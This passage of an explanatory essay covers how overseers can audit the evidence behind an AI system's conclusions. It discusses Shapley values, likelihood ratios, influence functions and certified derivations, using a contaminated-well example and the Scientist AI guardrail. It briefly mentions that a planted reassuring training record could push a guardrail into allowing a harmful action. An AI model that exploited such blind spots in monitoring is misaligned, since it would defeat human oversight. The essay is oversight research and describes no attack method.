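The three facts have the same Shapley values for the second and third conclusions, although the second fails if any fact is withdrawn and the third still holds if any two are. The values match because they always add up to 1 and the three facts play equal parts in both cases. An overseer therefore can't use Shapley values to tell how fragile a conclusion is.

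Shapley values are more useful for comparing facts within one conclusion. If the well had 50 positive reports instead of two, the map would have a Shapley value of 50/51 and each report would have 1/2,550, so an overseer with time to check only one document should check the map.

Both measures can be hard to compute. Finding a fact's responsibility is NP-hard for some queries. Livshits and colleagues showed that, among single-rule queries that use no relation twice, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for exactly those queries whose probabilities can. Shapley values are therefore hard to compute for the question of whether any town with a school is exposed, just as probabilities were. In 2022, Deutch and colleagues showed how to compute Shapley values from the same compiled forms that make probabilities easy to compute.

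### When two supports are really one

The overseer may care more about sources than about individual facts. If both reports came from laboratory A, the overseer can replace L1 and L2 with A in the annotation. With minimal support sets, (A + A)M simplifies to AM, so the conclusion needs both the laboratory and the map. Scientist AI's training records would allow the same substitution because their metadata gives the source of each claim.

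This works only for origins that somebody recorded. Suppose two laboratories wrote the reports but tested water from the same bottle, and neither report mentions this. If the bottle had a token, S, the annotation would be S(L1 + L2)M, and withdrawing S would defeat the conclusion. Without that token, the annotation is (L1 + L2)M, just as it would be if each laboratory had taken its own sample. The overseer would believe that the two reports must fail separately before the well is cleared, although one mislabelled bottle would invalidate both.

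No calculation on the annotation can detect that the laboratories shared a sample, because the annotation is the same whether or not they did. The overseer needs other evidence, such as measurements that are identical to the third decimal place or a shared sampling date. A Bayesian world model might do better here than a Datalog program because it can estimate the probability that the laboratories shared a sample, provided that its hypotheses include this possibility and it has relevant data.

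A complete record can also lead to a false conclusion. The map may be out of date, or the contamination rule may count harmless traces of solvent as contamination. The warning is then wrong even though every step in the derivation follows the rules. In *PAGR*, a proposal for giving language models checked facts, Wang and Wu (2026) state that all the derived facts are true if all the base facts are true and every rule is valid. They add that putting a source into the system does not establish its accuracy.

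### Enough evidence and strong evidence

So far we have treated evidence as either enough for a conclusion or not. Real evidence often only raises or lowers the probability of a conclusion.

Suppose the office starts out thinking that the well is as likely to be contaminated as not, which gives odds of 1 to 1. Laboratory 1 finds solvent, a result that is four times as likely from a contaminated well as from a clean one. Laboratory 2 finds none, which is half as likely from a contaminated well. These numbers, 4 and 1/2, are *likelihood ratios*. If the laboratories' errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each ratio:

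```
both results:         1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2    probability 2/3 = 0.67
without the second:   1 × 4       = 4    probability 4/5 = 0.80
```

Withdrawing the second result, which is negative, raises the probability of contamination from 0.67 to 0.80, but the support record can't show this. The contamination rule uses only positive reports, so the annotation is L1 with or without the second result. A different positive rule wouldn't help, because setting a token to 0 can never increase a sum of products in any of the semirings used for this purpose. Rules with "not" could make the negative result cancel the conclusion, but that would still give a yes-or-no answer instead of a change in probability.

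A missing fact has the value 0 in a provenance product and makes the whole product 0, while a missing observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule and leaves the odds unchanged. The office could therefore keep a list of likelihood ratios beside the support record and test the effect of withdrawing an observation by setting its ratio to 1.

Such a list can lead to double counting when its entries share a hidden source. If both laboratories find solvent and each result has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. If the second laboratory copied the first one's result, its report adds nothing, and the probability is 0.80.

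Listing minimal support sets is less helpful when a decision rests on many weak observations. Suppose 20 independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together they raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.975, and withdrawing any one of them lowers it only to 0.970. If the office acts at 0.95, any 17 of the observations are enough, so the decision has 1,140 minimal support sets. An overseer would learn more from one sentence explaining how the evidence adds up.

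These cases matter for the main safety use of Scientist AI, as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. An overseer who audits a decision to allow an action needs to know which records keep that estimate *low*. If the low estimate depends mostly on one reassuring record, withdrawing that record might push the estimate over the threshold. Somebody could also have planted the record. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the training data to cause a particular effect, and leave such attacks outside their analysis.

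The Bayesian posterior conditions on the whole dataset, so every record could affect any answer. Finding the exact effect of withdrawing a record would require recomputing the posterior without it. In Scientist AI, the dataset is fixed during training and new observations are added in a later training run, so withdrawing a record would presumably also require a later run.

An easier test is to ask the Predictor how likely contamination is if somebody mislabelled the bottle behind report 1, since it accepts conditions as part of a question. The answer would be useful, but it would be another prediction from the same network. Learning that a report is wrong can also affect the probability differently from never having received it.

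### Knowledge stored in trained weights

What a neural network has learned from its training data usually has no provenance annotation to evaluate. *Training-data attribution* is an attempt to estimate how the network's output would change if some of that data were missing. The direct method is to remove the data and train again, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for millions of documents.

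In 2017, Koh and Liang brought *influence functions* from statistics to modern machine learning as a shortcut. Training looks for weights that minimise the average loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training examples. Suppose it has found them. If one removes one of the n examples, the new weights are approximately

```
new weights = old weights + (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g
```

Here g, the gradient, measures how the loss on the removed example changes with each weight. The matrix H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the old weights. Where it curves steeply, the other examples constrain the weights more tightly, so removing one example changes the weights less. From the estimated change in the weights, one can calculate the change in any answer.

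For example, a model with a single weight might predict the average of three solvent readings, 2, 4 and 9. With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is 5 and H is 1. For the reading of 9, g is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that removing this reading would lower the weight by 4/3, to 3.67. The weight would actually fall to 3, the average of 2 and 4. With 300 readings, the predicted change would be too small by only one part in 300.

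Large neural networks violate the assumptions behind this formula. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, there may be many minima, and H is too large to calculate directly. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated H to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK, from the same year, replaces the network with a linear approximation and averages the results from several trained copies.

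To test such a method, researchers remove random groups of examples, retrain the model and compare the real changes with the predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom, who introduced a method called MAGIC in 2025, noted that existing methods' estimates for large networks often correlate only weakly with the real changes. MAGIC instead calculates how each example affected the final result by working back through the whole training run. In their tests, its predictions were close to the best possible. The method requires access to the entire training process, and researchers have to repeat the calculation for every output they want to explain.

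Even an accurate estimate of a document's influence on a model doesn't show whether the document supports the model's conclusion. In a paper presented in 2025, Chang and colleagues traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter language model back to a training corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. Their influence method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. A document can influence an answer by teaching the model how similar sentences usually end, and such a document would be useless to an overseer who wants to know whether anyone tested the well.

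Like other removal tests, influence scores also miss alternative support. If a model learned about the contaminated well from two identical reports, each report has a score near zero. Methods that add up individual scores would predict that removing both reports has almost no effect, although the model might no longer know about the contamination.

People outside the company that trained the model may be unable to run these tests. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) discusses how hard it is to tell whether a model reasoned its way to a scientific result or repeated someone else's work, and names the opacity of the training data as one of the main obstacles.

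### Models with checkable derivations

Supporters of explicit models can reply that much of this difficulty is avoidable. If a system stores its facts and rules as symbols and derives conclusions with a program, the program can record each derivation, so no one has to estimate which data each conclusion depends on.

PAGR takes this approach while still using neural networks. It labels each statement as *base*, *derived* or *hypothesis*. A base fact needs evidence from an accepted source, and a derived fact needs a derivation that software can check. Anything that only a neural network or language model has proposed remains a hypothesis, however confident the model is. To promote it, someone must supply new evidence or a valid derivation.

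The neural networks help find relevant facts, and Wang and Wu prove that replacing all of them wouldn't change the criterion for certifying a fact. It could change which certified facts the system finds. In the well example, a bad network might fail to retrieve the second report, but it couldn't create a third one. An overseer should therefore still worry about omissions, especially if the missing fact is the laboratory's withdrawal notice.

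Certification limits what PAGR can cover. Wang and Wu describe PAGR as a mathematical blueprint, and its certified part accepts only a finite set of entities and rules without "not". Someone has to write the rules, and a person or a program has to turn documents into base facts. If a language model does that work, its misreadings become base facts that look the same as correct ones, and further conclusions are derived from them. The certified part also can't assign a probability, such as 0.67, to a well being contaminated, because it either derives a fact or doesn't.

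Scientist AI takes nearly the opposite approach. It could assign a probability to any claim stated in words, even if nobody has written a rule for it, but its answers come from a network, and an overseer can't trace exactly which evidence supports them. Its explanations may contain explicit causal theories, which makes it easier to inspect than an ordinary language model, but these explanations still aren't derivations from named records.

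The two can be combined. *AI Safety* (2026) argues for placing Scientist AI inside a wider system with independent verification and controls on what the AI can do. Google Research's *Science One Framework*, a narrower example of independent checking, audits scientific papers written by AI systems. One of its checks reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the score in the paper. This check needs no access to the model's reasoning, but it works only because the claim is about a repeatable calculation.

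A health office could use a learned world model to identify possible exposure in the town, and then require a derivation from named reports before it issues a warning. But the lack of a derivation would be a poor reason to decide that the town is safe. If the learned model gives exposure a probability of 0.3 and the rules derive nothing, it may only be that no one has tested the well, so the office should take a sample.
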